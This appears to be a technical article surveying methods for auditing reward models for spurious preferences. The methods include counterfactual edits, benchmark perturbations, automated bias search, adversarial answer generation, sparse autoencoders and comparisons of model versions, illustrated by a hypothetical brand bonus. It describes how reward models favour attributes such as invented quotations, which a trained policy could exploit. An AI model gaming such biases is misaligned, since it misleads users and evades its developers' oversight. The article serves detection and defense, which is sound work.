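Even a careful edit changes some wording, and a model may react to almost any such change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The result of the gender swap was therefore weak evidence that the model was sensitive to gender in particular.

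Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this standard to an earlier medical study, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same comparison still showed a clear gender bias in another task, where models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

This problem affects bias strength less than it affects a count of changed answers, because random reactions to wording raise some scores and lower others, so they tend to average out. A consistent preference for the rewriter's wording doesn't average out, so for some attributes, including emoji, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite. For Tavrell, the control rewrite could insert another brand in the same place.

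### Harmless edits and substantive ones

Before scoring a pair, the developer has to decide what the edit should do to the score. For an answer about kettles, the expectations might be:

| Edit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|
| Replace Tavrell with an equally good brand | None |
| Rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning | None, or very little |
| Give the wrong capacity for the kettle | Lower |
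| Add a correct warning that the kettle has been recalled | Higher |

A reward model that gives every answer the same score would pass any test that used only harmless edits, so a developer also needs substantive edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses both kinds in training, treating one answer as better in pairs that differ in quality and treating pairs with only a neutral difference as ties.

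#### Harmless edits in reWordBench

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos and paraphrases. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. The paper tests ten of the top reward models on RewardBench as of December 2024. The table shows two of these models' accuracy before and after seven of the changes.

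| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2, 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Put ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% |
| Replace letters with neighbouring keys in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
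| Swap the format of the final answers in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Label each line of correct code "bad" and each line of wrong code "good" | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |
| Add the wrong code after the correct code, where it never runs, and vice versa | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% |

The mathematics pairs in RewardBench contain a shortcut, because the correct solution always puts its result in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork model's accuracy dropped by 23 points, while InternLM2's did not fall. This difference was not visible in their accuracy on the original pairs, which was 95% for Skywork and 94% for InternLM2.

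Some of the losses may be legitimate. A language model wrote the paraphrases and could have blurred the detail that made one answer better. That would push accuracy toward 50%, but it wouldn't explain accuracies of 22% or 15%, where the reward model usually chose the wrong code.

An irrelevant edit can also raise accuracy. Another model, QRM, went from 70% to 91% accuracy when every line of code in both answers had the comment "bad".

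The classifier with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes also moved the scores a lot but had little effect on accuracy, which Wu and colleagues warn could make reinforcement learning unstable.

Most of these edits change both answers in the same way, so a bonus for the edit itself would cancel out. *DynaCF* (2026) avoids this by editing only the preferred answer, for example by removing its formatting, and recording how much the margin changes. Bias strength also avoids this because only one version has the attribute.

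#### A more robust model with lower accuracy

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase by penalizing the squared difference between the scores. On RewardBench's Chat Hard section, the edits lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1% and the new model's from 66.4% to 57.7%. A developer who compared accuracy on the original pairs would have picked the ordinary model, which scored 4.2 points higher.

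The new reward model was still more useful for selecting answers and for training. When a language model judged the comparisons, answers selected with the new reward model, or written by models trained with it, won up to 59% of the time against those obtained with the ordinary one.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) similarly finds that some models that judge robots from video had better average accuracy than others but were less consistent when only the wording of the instruction changed. With one kind of rewording, some general-purpose models switched their judgment between success and failure on more than half of the recordings.

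### Reward Auditor, step by step

*Reward Auditor*, by Zang and colleagues, tests whether an edit lowers a reward model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the better answer in a preference pair.

For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the confidence before the edit minus the confidence after it, $\bar{\Delta}$ the average of these changes, and $s_\Delta$ their standard deviation. The test statistic and the effect size are

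$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad e = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}.$$

Suppose the average confidence on 100 pairs falls from 90% to 86%, and the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then the t-statistic is $t = 4$ and the effect size is $e = 0.4$, even if the model ranks every pair in the same order as before.

A paired permutation test then measures how often chance would produce a value of $t$ this large. If the edit had no systematic effect, "before" and "after" would be interchangeable within each pair, and swapping them would only reverse the sign of $\Delta_i$. The audit reverses signs at random $B$ times and counts the $c$ cases in which $t$ is at least as large as the observed value. The p-value is

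$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

If none of 999 random reversals produces a $t$ of 4 or more, $p$ is 0.001. The reward model fails only if $p$ is below the significance level and $e$ exceeds the developer's chosen tolerance. Without a tolerance, a model would fail a large enough test because of a trivial change.

Zang and colleagues repeat the test for ten kinds of edit. Five change the prompt: emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant link and typos. The other five change the answers: synonyms, added length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with added length and formatting. They limit false alarms with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method that applies a looser threshold where real effects seem more common.

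One drawback of using confidence is that it hardly changes when one answer is far ahead. If a margin shrinks from 6 to 4, confidence falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. Average margin, which bias strength uses, would show the full change of 2.

#### What the audits found

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on chat pairs from *RM-Bench*. Substituting synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models, and translation reduced that of 22. For the main Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the effect sizes were 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation. Edits that lengthened answers or added formatting raised its confidence. Across the models, confidence fell less on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

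A reward model that passes the test may still fail on other pairs or edits. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had no significant loss under any of the ten edits, but paraphrasing lowered its accuracy in *reWordBench* from 83% to 68%.

Zang and colleagues tested whether the audit predicts what happens in training. They used five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones to train two policies each, one under normal conditions and one with edited prompts and restyled answers. GPT-4o then compared each pair of policies. The policy trained under altered conditions won less often when the reward model's risk score was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

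That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose models from two separate risk groups. If every low-risk model had done better than every high-risk one, with a random order within each group, the correlation would still have averaged about −0.76. The experiment also altered training with the same kinds of edit that the audit used. It shows that the audit can predict problems with those edits, but it doesn't test whether it can predict a new tendency, such as naming a brand.

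### Who decides what should be neutral

None of these calculations can determine whether a preference is acceptable. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own method, which measures how sensitive a model is to an attribute but not whether it should be. For example, a patient's gender is irrelevant to some medical questions but essential to others.

Edits that researchers treat as harmless can be debatable. Someone who asks a question in English may have good reason to prefer an English answer, so a loss of confidence after translation isn't always a fault.

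Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, and count an attribute as a bias only if the reward model prefers it on average and the judge prefers the version without it more often than not. This is practical for large tests, but it won't flag any preference that the judge shares with the reward model. The people responsible for the policy's intended behavior should make the decisions about brands, political opinions or personality, and they should record the result they expect before seeing the scores.

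These tests also cover only attributes that someone has named. Liu and colleagues list seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Testing a named attribute can reveal much that overall accuracy does not. Liu and colleagues edited the final layer of the reward model RM-Mistral, choosing the strength of each edit to change the rewards as much as possible while limiting the loss of accuracy on ordinary validation pairs. A single edit raised accuracy from 20.3% to 51.7% on a separate set of 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer.

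A reward model with a Tavrell bonus could pass a test of all seven attributes. It could also pass *reWordBench* and Reward Auditor, because none of their edits adds a brand name to only one of the two answers. A developer who has no reason to suspect Tavrell needs a way to find candidate attributes before testing them.

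## Searching for preferences nobody thought to test

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the bias-strength measure, built a program in which a language model reads answers with their reward scores and suggests what the reward model might be rewarding. The program tests each suggestion on counterfactual pairs, keeps the most promising suggestions and tries variations on them. It uses only the reward model's scores, so a developer can run it without access to the reward model's weights.

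### The search step by step

The researchers began with 20 narrow topics, such as debugging Python code, interpreting a dream and drafting a work email. For each topic, one language model invented situations and another wrote several prompts for each situation. The researchers had found it hard to get coherent groups of harmless prompts from public chat logs.

The search used narrow topics because a reward model may favour an attribute only on certain prompts. The main Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, had a bias strength for lists of 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but only 0.02 on the broad mixture. A search that used only the mixture would almost certainly have missed this preference.

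Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the Skywork model scored their answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed attributes that might explain the order. Its instructions didn't mention reward model biases, because mentioning them might have led it to list biases described in its training data. The researchers also reversed the scores it saw, to encourage it to look for faults in the answers that Skywork had scored highest.

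After merging similar proposals, the program had 64 candidate attributes per topic. A language model rewrote answers to add each attribute. The program then measured the bias strength and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the attribute. The best candidates raise the reward a lot but make the answer worse in the judge's view. The program kept the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, which is the set of candidates that no other beats on both measures. A language model wrote four variations on each, and the program tested those too. After five rounds, it had tried 320 attributes on each topic and kept ten.

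Wang and colleagues tested these finalists on unseen prompts, using three language models for the rewriting instead of one and correcting for multiple tests. They then removed duplicates and any attributes that people wouldn't mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The last test used another set of unseen prompts and required an effect to be significant at the 1% level with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

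### What the search found

The table shows six of the 17 candidates. The bias strengths are for rewrites by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

| Attribute | Topic | Bias strength | Judge prefers the version with it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2% | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 8–18% | Yes |
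| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 17–26% | Yes |
| Technical terms explained in brackets | The model's own consciousness | 2.16, 1.47, 1.54 | 26–39% | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50% | No |
| Long bullet points | Ideas for TikTok videos | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 18–33% | No |

Wang and colleagues found the triple spaces the most surprising. The discovery began when a typo in one sampled answer led the language model to propose spelling and typing errors as an attribute. These errors lowered the reward by 0.40 on average, but the program kept the candidate, probably because the judge almost always preferred the answer without errors. The next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. Then came extra spacing, which raised the reward by 0.91, and finally triple spaces.

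Across all 20 topics, the bias strength for triple spaces ranged from +2.37 for requests to confirm a conspiracy theory to −3.68 for work emails. It was positive on 13 topics and negative on 7, with an average of only 0.07. In a test that mixed the topics equally, triple spaces would have appeared to have almost no effect on the reward.

The preference for unsourced quotations prompted the researchers to test whether the model favored false but plausible details more generally, and it did. In one pair, the original answer included a caveat that a feature's addition in a video game update couldn't be verified, and the rewritten answer added an invented statement from the game's developer. Correcting only the reward for quotations might therefore leave most of the problem in place.

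#### The effect of the judge and the rewriter

Adding "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with all three rewriters. The phrase failed the test only because the judge had no preference. A bonus for Tavrell could fail for the same reason, since a judge has no grounds to prefer one good brand of kettle to another. Wang and colleagues note that their method works for any two models that score answers, so a developer looking for a shift could replace the judge with the previous version of the reward model.

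A pass shows only that the reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagree, so it is not proof of a fault. For example, someone new to a subject may be glad to have technical terms explained in brackets. The researchers used a language model as the judge because human judgements are expensive. They expect any capable, well-aligned model to give similar results, but they report no comparison of judges.

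The long bullet points had a bias strength of 6.37 when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but under 1 with the other two rewriters. Two more of the failed candidates had the same pattern. The search had used only GPT-5 mini to save money, so it probably selected some attributes because of other changes that GPT-5 mini makes when it adds them. Using several rewriters at the end caught these cases, but they had already taken places that other candidates could have filled.

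### Testing whether the search finds a known bias

A list of ten confirmed biases gives no indication of how many the search missed. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues added biases to a reward model artificially and checked whether the language model proposed them. They used attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists. Every answer with the attribute got a bonus of $b$, and every answer got random noise $\varepsilon$:

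$$r_{\text{test}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,a(y) + \varepsilon.$$

The same reward model also served as the judge, with $b$ subtracted instead of added, which guaranteed that the two disagreed about the attribute. The experiment covered only the first step of the search, in which the language model reads scored answers and proposes attributes.

#### Noise in the scores

The researchers first kept the bonus for "Sure" and similar openings fixed and increased the noise. Even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, the language model could still propose the right attribute.

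This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the language model names an attribute when the scores contain almost no information about it, something other than the scores must have led it there. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the attributes it proposes don't always separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. An opening like "Sure" is easy to guess because it is a familiar chatbot habit and comes first in the answer. A brand name in the middle of an answer about kettles is much less conspicuous, and the language model might need clear scores to single it out.

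#### How often the attribute appears

The researchers then chose combinations of attribute and topic so that the attribute appeared in anywhere from a few to nearly all of the sampled answers. The language model proposed the right attribute much more often when many answers had it and many lacked it than when few or nearly all had it. Random preference pairs also work less well when an attribute is rare or nearly universal.

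The search is therefore weakest at finding rare attributes. Suppose the language model reads six answers to each shopping prompt. If 5% of answers name Tavrell, about 26% of these groups contain the name. If one answer in 1,000 names it, only 0.6% do. Even in those groups, the name is only one of many differences between the answers, which also vary in length, tone and advice. None of the 20 topics Wang and colleagues used was about shopping, so their search would not have included these prompts.

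The exact success rates are uncertain because each comes from only ten attempts. If eight of ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%.

#### Whether more rounds help

Later rounds can reach attributes that the samples don't contain. Five of the 17 final candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in 0.0% of the original answers. But triple spaces were a few small steps away from a typo. A language model starting from "names a specific brand" would have to guess which brand to try before it could find the Tavrell bonus.

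Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tried 320 attributes per topic. Five rounds with four variations per candidate worked best, followed by three rounds with eight variations, and then a single round with all 320. They ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed validation, so they say firm conclusions would need more runs.

They think the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias in the Skywork model. The recall experiment supports that for attributes common in the samples. It gives little evidence that the search would find a narrow shift, which may be neither obvious nor pervasive.

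### Biases that a policy may never learn

Optimization can only strengthen habits a policy already has. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that some of the biases they found, most clearly the one involving triple spaces, may be too far from a policy's normal writing for training to pick up.

The researchers still consider such biases worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict whether or when they will matter. A developer with limited time could first check how often each attribute appears in the current policy's answers, then prioritize correcting biases toward the attributes that already appear. But a rare attribute with a large bonus can spread over a long training run, so a low count justifies postponing the correction but not abandoning it.

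The experiments also cover only one family of reward models because calls to the judge were expensive. The invented prompts may differ from what real users ask.

### Generating failures with the reward model itself

A program can write individual answers that the reward model scores wrongly, instead of describing a bias. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this with a method called REFORM. It takes a reward model, a set of preference pairs and two policies, one trained on the pairs as they are and the other on the same pairs with reversed labels. It produces good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores.

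To write a good answer with a low score, REFORM uses the policy trained on the original labels. For each new token, it takes the policy's five most likely choices and picks one that gives a low reward, with some weight on likelihood so that the text stays readable. To write a bad answer with a high score, it uses the policy trained on reversed labels and picks tokens that raise the reward. The method requires scoring unfinished answers, which reward models don't normally do, and Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that these scores are an imperfect guide.

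REFORM then compares each new answer's score with the scores of the original pair. It counts a reward model failure if a good new answer scores below the original worse answer or a bad new answer scores above the original better one.

On two safety-related datasets, the method found low-scoring good answers more successfully than random edits or prompts based on a list of attributes. It had no such advantage with high-scoring bad answers. It found more high-scoring bad answers when allowed ten or more choices per token, but the text became less readable.

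Pathmanathan and Huang generated failures for 5% of the training pairs, added them to the data and retrained the reward model from scratch. They report that robustness to edits such as padding and misspelling improved by 35 to 45% on average. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs went from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, the standard error is about 2 points, so neither fall is clear evidence of a change. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no benefit from the retraining, and perhaps a small loss.

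The failures don't work well as training data on their own. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing reward model on them without the original pairs, its accuracy fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than chance.

#### Examples without reasons

REFORM's main weakness is that it finds failures without explaining them. In one published example, a refusal to suggest a prank involving someone's shampoo scored −3.56, while an answer that suggested cat litter and crushed vitamins, which might cause an allergic reaction, scored 0.73. The refusal was also long and garbled, with non-words such as "rabbbiath", so part of its low score may be deserved. A developer would have to test edited versions to find out how much comes from the garbling and how much from the refusal.

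REFORM could expose the Tavrell bonus if the preference pairs included shopping prompts and the policy ranked the name among its five most likely continuations. The bonus would then steer REFORM towards the name, and a developer might notice the name recurring in bad answers with high scores. REFORM could not write the name if the policy ranked it sixth or lower.

### Explaining pairs and checking the explanations

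*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Given a pair of scored answers, the language model generates a few short descriptions of behaviours that might account for the difference, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. Like the search by Wang and colleagues, this method doesn't need a list of attributes in advance.

The explainer, a language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters, first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then writes several explanations for each pair, and another language model tests them by editing both answers. If an explanation is right, adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower the reward. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a further round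 of training. After that, the explainer can explain new pairs without edits, although its explanations still need checking.

On 300 unseen pairs scored by the reward model FsfairX, 48.44% of the best explainer's descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o and 21.05% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If any change in the right direction counts as a pass, edits with random effects would pass both tests about 25% of the time. The trained explainer is therefore clearly better than guessing, but more than half of its descriptions remain unconfirmed.

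The paper also uses the explainer to look for biases. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it identifies six suspicious habits:

- repeating the same content at greater length
- more formal or technical wording
- restating the details of the user's question
- bringing in related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more forceful wording
- precise-sounding estimates of uncertainty

These habits can all appear on almost any topic, as one would expect from so few pairs. If one pair in 1,000 is about shopping and has Tavrell in exactly one answer, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing no such pair. The explainer could be applied to many more pairs, but the later step that groups similar explanations into general patterns could still drop a rare attribute.

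To test whether the six habits mattered, the researchers added them to the worse answers in existing preference pairs and fine-tuned the reward model on the modified pairs. RM-Mistral's score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.22 to 78.70. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.22, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the habits. On a smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the targeted data raised the score only from 76.94 to 77.97.

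### Looking inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder works on a reward model's internal activity instead of its scores. When a reward model reads an answer, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a single number usually has no clear meaning. The autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild this list by combining a few "features" from a large collection. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something recognizable, such as a refusal or a type of formatting.

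*SAFER* applies this method to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. If $h$ is the list of numbers at one layer, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - c)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + c,$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $c$ are learned. TopK keeps the 64 largest of 16,384 values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt list $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. The input is therefore the reward model's weights and a large amount of text, and the output is thousands of features that someone still has to interpret.

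To find the important ones, *SAFER* adds up each feature's activity in the preferred answers, $A_i^+$, and in the rejected answers, $A_i^-$. It then calculates

$$s_i = \frac{A_i^+ - A_i^-}{A_i^+ + A_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average total activity of a feature. GPT-4o reads examples of the features with the largest positive or negative scores and rates how relevant each is to safety. Its ratings matched people's exactly for more than 80% of 500 features. The paper keeps 32 features and uses them to decide which preference pairs look mislabelled or unhelpful. Removing 4% of the pairs this way raised the smaller model's RewardBench safety score from 92.30 to 94.20, which is about 14 of the 740 pairs.

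This procedure is badly suited to finding an unknown narrow preference. The constant $C$ prevents rarely active features from getting high scores by chance, but it also gives low scores to rare features that matter. If $C$ is 100, a feature with an activity of 1 in preferred answers and 0 in rejected ones scores about 0.01. A common feature with activities of 120 and 80 scores 0.13, even though it separates the two groups less cleanly. The procedure then uses safety ratings to discard any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers for reasons unrelated to safety, which would include a feature for brand names or goblins.

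A developer could drop the safety ratings and inspect every feature that affects the reward. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, tried such a broader search on a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with about 32,000 features in each of six layers. They doubted that their version could find spurious features across a large dataset without guidance, because it had missed some of the features that affected the reward. They also weren't sure it was better than reading the answers the reward model scores highly. Wang and colleagues had little success in early attempts to find undesirable features that raise the reward, though they still think the approach deserves more work.

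Autoencoders are more useful once a developer has a specific result to explain. *SteerRM*, for example, started with the known problem of formatting and found Markdown features. Riggs and Brinkmann think the most practical use is to compare two answers and find the features that account for the difference between them.

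## Comparing reward model versions on the policy's own answers

A developer who still has the old reward model can look for a shift without first choosing an attribute to test. The developer scores the same fresh answers from the policy with both versions and looks at where the scores differ. This requires no labels because it identifies only where the versions disagree, not which one is right.

The policy's own answers are better than benchmark pairs for comparing reward model versions because training will score answers like them. If the policy has started naming Tavrell, its answers will contain the name even if no benchmark does. Reward models can also be worse at judging the policy's own answers, as Razin and colleagues found with the ordinary reward models they tested.

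### From samples to a short list

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend first sampling about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, with the same sampling settings as in training, and scoring every answer with both versions of the reward model.

The two versions may use different scales, so the developer has to standardize the scores before subtracting them. Wang and colleagues standardize with the same constants that training will use. Group relative policy optimization divides scores by their standard deviation within each prompt, so the comparison should do the same for that algorithm.

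Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the standardized scores from the old and new versions, and let $\Delta(y) = s_1(y) - s_0(y)$. The disagreement about two answers to the same prompt is

$$D(y,y') = \big|\,[s_1(y) - s_1(y')] - [s_0(y) - s_0(y')]\,\big| = |\Delta(y) - \Delta(y')|.$$

For each prompt, the largest disagreement is therefore between the answer whose score rose most and the one whose score fell most. In the earlier example of three sound answers about kettles, the Tavrell answer's score rose by 0.3 and the other two scores didn't change, so both pairs that include that answer have a disagreement of 0.3.

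Real score changes also contain noise from retraining. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 per answer, or about 0.5 for the margin between two answers, and 5% of the answers to shopping prompts name Tavrell. If the developer sets a cut-off for the score change that 1% of the other answers exceed, about 7% of the Tavrell answers will exceed it. Tavrell answers then make up 27% of the shopping answers above the cut-off, compared with 5% of all shopping answers. But if shopping prompts are only 1% of the sample and the developer ranks answers from all topics together, Tavrell answers make up about 0.3% of the selection. The developer should therefore rank answers separately for each topic.

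#### Describing the disagreements

The next step is to find out what the answers with the largest score changes have in common. For each prompt, a program can compare the average change for answers that contain a given word or format with the average for answers that don't. OpenAI's goblin audit made a similar within-task comparison for two words that someone had already noticed. A program could test every word in the sample and limit the false discovery rate.

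Detecting broader traits, such as tone, requires a language model to read the answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a procedure in which a language model describes how pairs of texts differ and then condenses its notes into a few hypotheses. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) applied this kind of method to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The method found that the newer version used tables more often, and a count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Because that change is large, the result is weak evidence that the method would find a word that appears in one answer per thousand.

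*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that prompts with high disagreement may simply produce longer answers, or answers that reach the length limit. Comparing these answers with others of similar length and score helps avoid mistaking a length effect for a new preference.

The developer needs human judges only at this point. 500 prompts with 16 answers each yield 60,000 possible pairs, but judging a few dozen from each group of disagreements may be enough to tell whether the new version is better or worse on that group. For Tavrell, the judges might split evenly, since both kettles are good, so the developer should also ask whether the attribute ought to affect the score.

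### Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the same measure of disagreement to rank ten reward models. They took 1,000 prompts from six existing tests, rewrote them to make leaked answers less useful, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged these 450 pairs of answers instead of all 10,000.

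The resulting ranking differs sharply from rankings on ordinary benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. The main Skywork-Reward-V2 model came last, although it had led RewardBench 2 and done well on *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li's test of whether reward models adjust to the style a user asks for.

| Reward model | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs | Pairwise accuracy on *RMGAP* |
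|---|---|---|
| URM, Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 49.9% | 67.3% |
| Skywork (2024), Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.1% | 64.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 37.6% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.9% | 68.0% |

The 24.9% is how often the main Skywork-V2 model agreed with the judge in its most extreme disagreements with other reward models. These may be unlike the cases it usually scores, so the figure doesn't mean that the model misranks three-quarters of all answers. When two reward models order a pair in opposite ways, only one can agree with the judge, so average agreement will be close to 50% however good the models are. Across the ten models it was 49.9%.

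Different preferences about length may explain part of the result. In several of the published examples, a reward model preferred a short answer while the judge preferred a fuller one, and Fein and colleagues had already found that some newer reward models penalize padding too heavily. The choice of judge seems to matter less. On 200 of the pairs, three language models agreed with one another at least 94.5% of the time and with the majority of three human researchers at least 92.5%.

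Luo and colleagues rescale each model's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A single extreme score can then shrink all of a model's other margins, so that the selection mostly reflects the other model's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation is less sensitive to outliers, so it is safer for comparing two versions.

They also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 disputed pairs. They report that its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, although the six domain scores they list average 58.0%. Its score in the Focus domain fell from 64.2% to 58.8%, so training on disputed pairs can itself cause a narrow shift.

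### A best-of-n rehearsal

To see whether a disagreement between two reward model versions matters, a developer can score the same 16 answers to each prompt with both versions, keep the answer each version scores highest, and compare how often an attribute appears in the two resulting sets. Using the old version as the baseline removes any preference that both versions share, including a justified preference for better answers that happen to have the attribute.

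Suppose an attribute appears in 0.1% of answers and the new version gives it a bonus so large that an answer with the attribute always beats one without it. The attribute will then appear in about 1.6% of the winners, by the ceiling formula for best-of-n sampling. With 500 prompts, the developer should see about 8 winners with the attribute, against 0.5 if it had no effect. The sample of 8,000 answers contains only about 8 with the attribute, and nearly all of them win.

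Looking for four or more cases is a strong test for one attribute, because chance would produce that many only about 0.2% of the time and the real effect would do so about 96% of the time. If the developer searches 10,000 equally rare words and applies the Bonferroni correction, significance requires seven cases, and the real effect would produce that many 69% of the time.

#### When the bonus is small

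Shapira and colleagues prove an exact formula for how best-of-n sampling changes the rate of a behaviour. If $p$ is an attribute's share of the policy's answers and no two scores tie, their result can be rearranged to give its share of the winners as

$$p_n = n\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[U^{\,n-1} \mid \text{attribute}\big],$$

where $U$ is the share of the policy's answers to that prompt that score no higher than the one in question. An answer at the 90th percentile has $U = 0.9$, so it beats 15 random rivals $0.9^{15} \approx 21\%$ of the time.

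The table applies this to the same 500 prompts, assuming that the other scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution and that the attribute is unrelated to quality.

| Bonus, in standard deviations of the scores for a prompt | Chance that an answer with the attribute wins | Expected cases in 500 winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 26% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 59% | 4.8 |
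| 3 | 87% | 6.9 |
| Always wins | Almost 100% | 7.9 |

A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would go undetected. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 325 answers with the attribute, which at a rate of 0.1% means sampling roughly 20,000 prompts. Once the developer knows which attribute to check, comparing the score changes directly is far more sensitive. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and retraining noise is 0.35 per answer and independent, about 11 answers with the attribute are enough.

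Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison of four reward models in *From Lists to Emojis*. They trained one on preference data without bold text or lists, and the other three on the same data plus a small share of pairs that favoured bold text, lists or both. On counterfactual pairs, the model trained to favour both preferred the version with bold text 83% of the time and the version with a list 80% of the time. When it selected among a policy's answers, the share of winners with bold text rose only from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Bold text and lists also became more common among the winners chosen by the reward model trained on the unaltered data, so the developer needs to compare the two versions at the same $n$ rather than compare winners with unselected answers.

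Selecting among the policy's answers with a reward model may not show what reinforcement learning with that model would do. Malik and colleagues list average results for eight strong reward models that matched the policy they were training. The correlation between the models' best-of-n results and their results after PPO training works out at 0.01. All eight were close in quality, which could weaken the correlation, but most successive versions of a reward model are also close in quality.

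### Forecasting the effect of training

Wang and colleagues' recipe goes on to predict how much training with the new version will change a behaviour. If $f$ measures the behaviour, such as the number of headers in an answer, the forecast change is

$$\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta)\big].$$

The developer computes the covariance among answers to the same prompt, then averages it over prompts. The factor $\kappa$ depends on the training run, and the developer can estimate it from a past run. For an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average score change between answers with and without it. Shapira and colleagues derive the same relationship for a weak optimizer.

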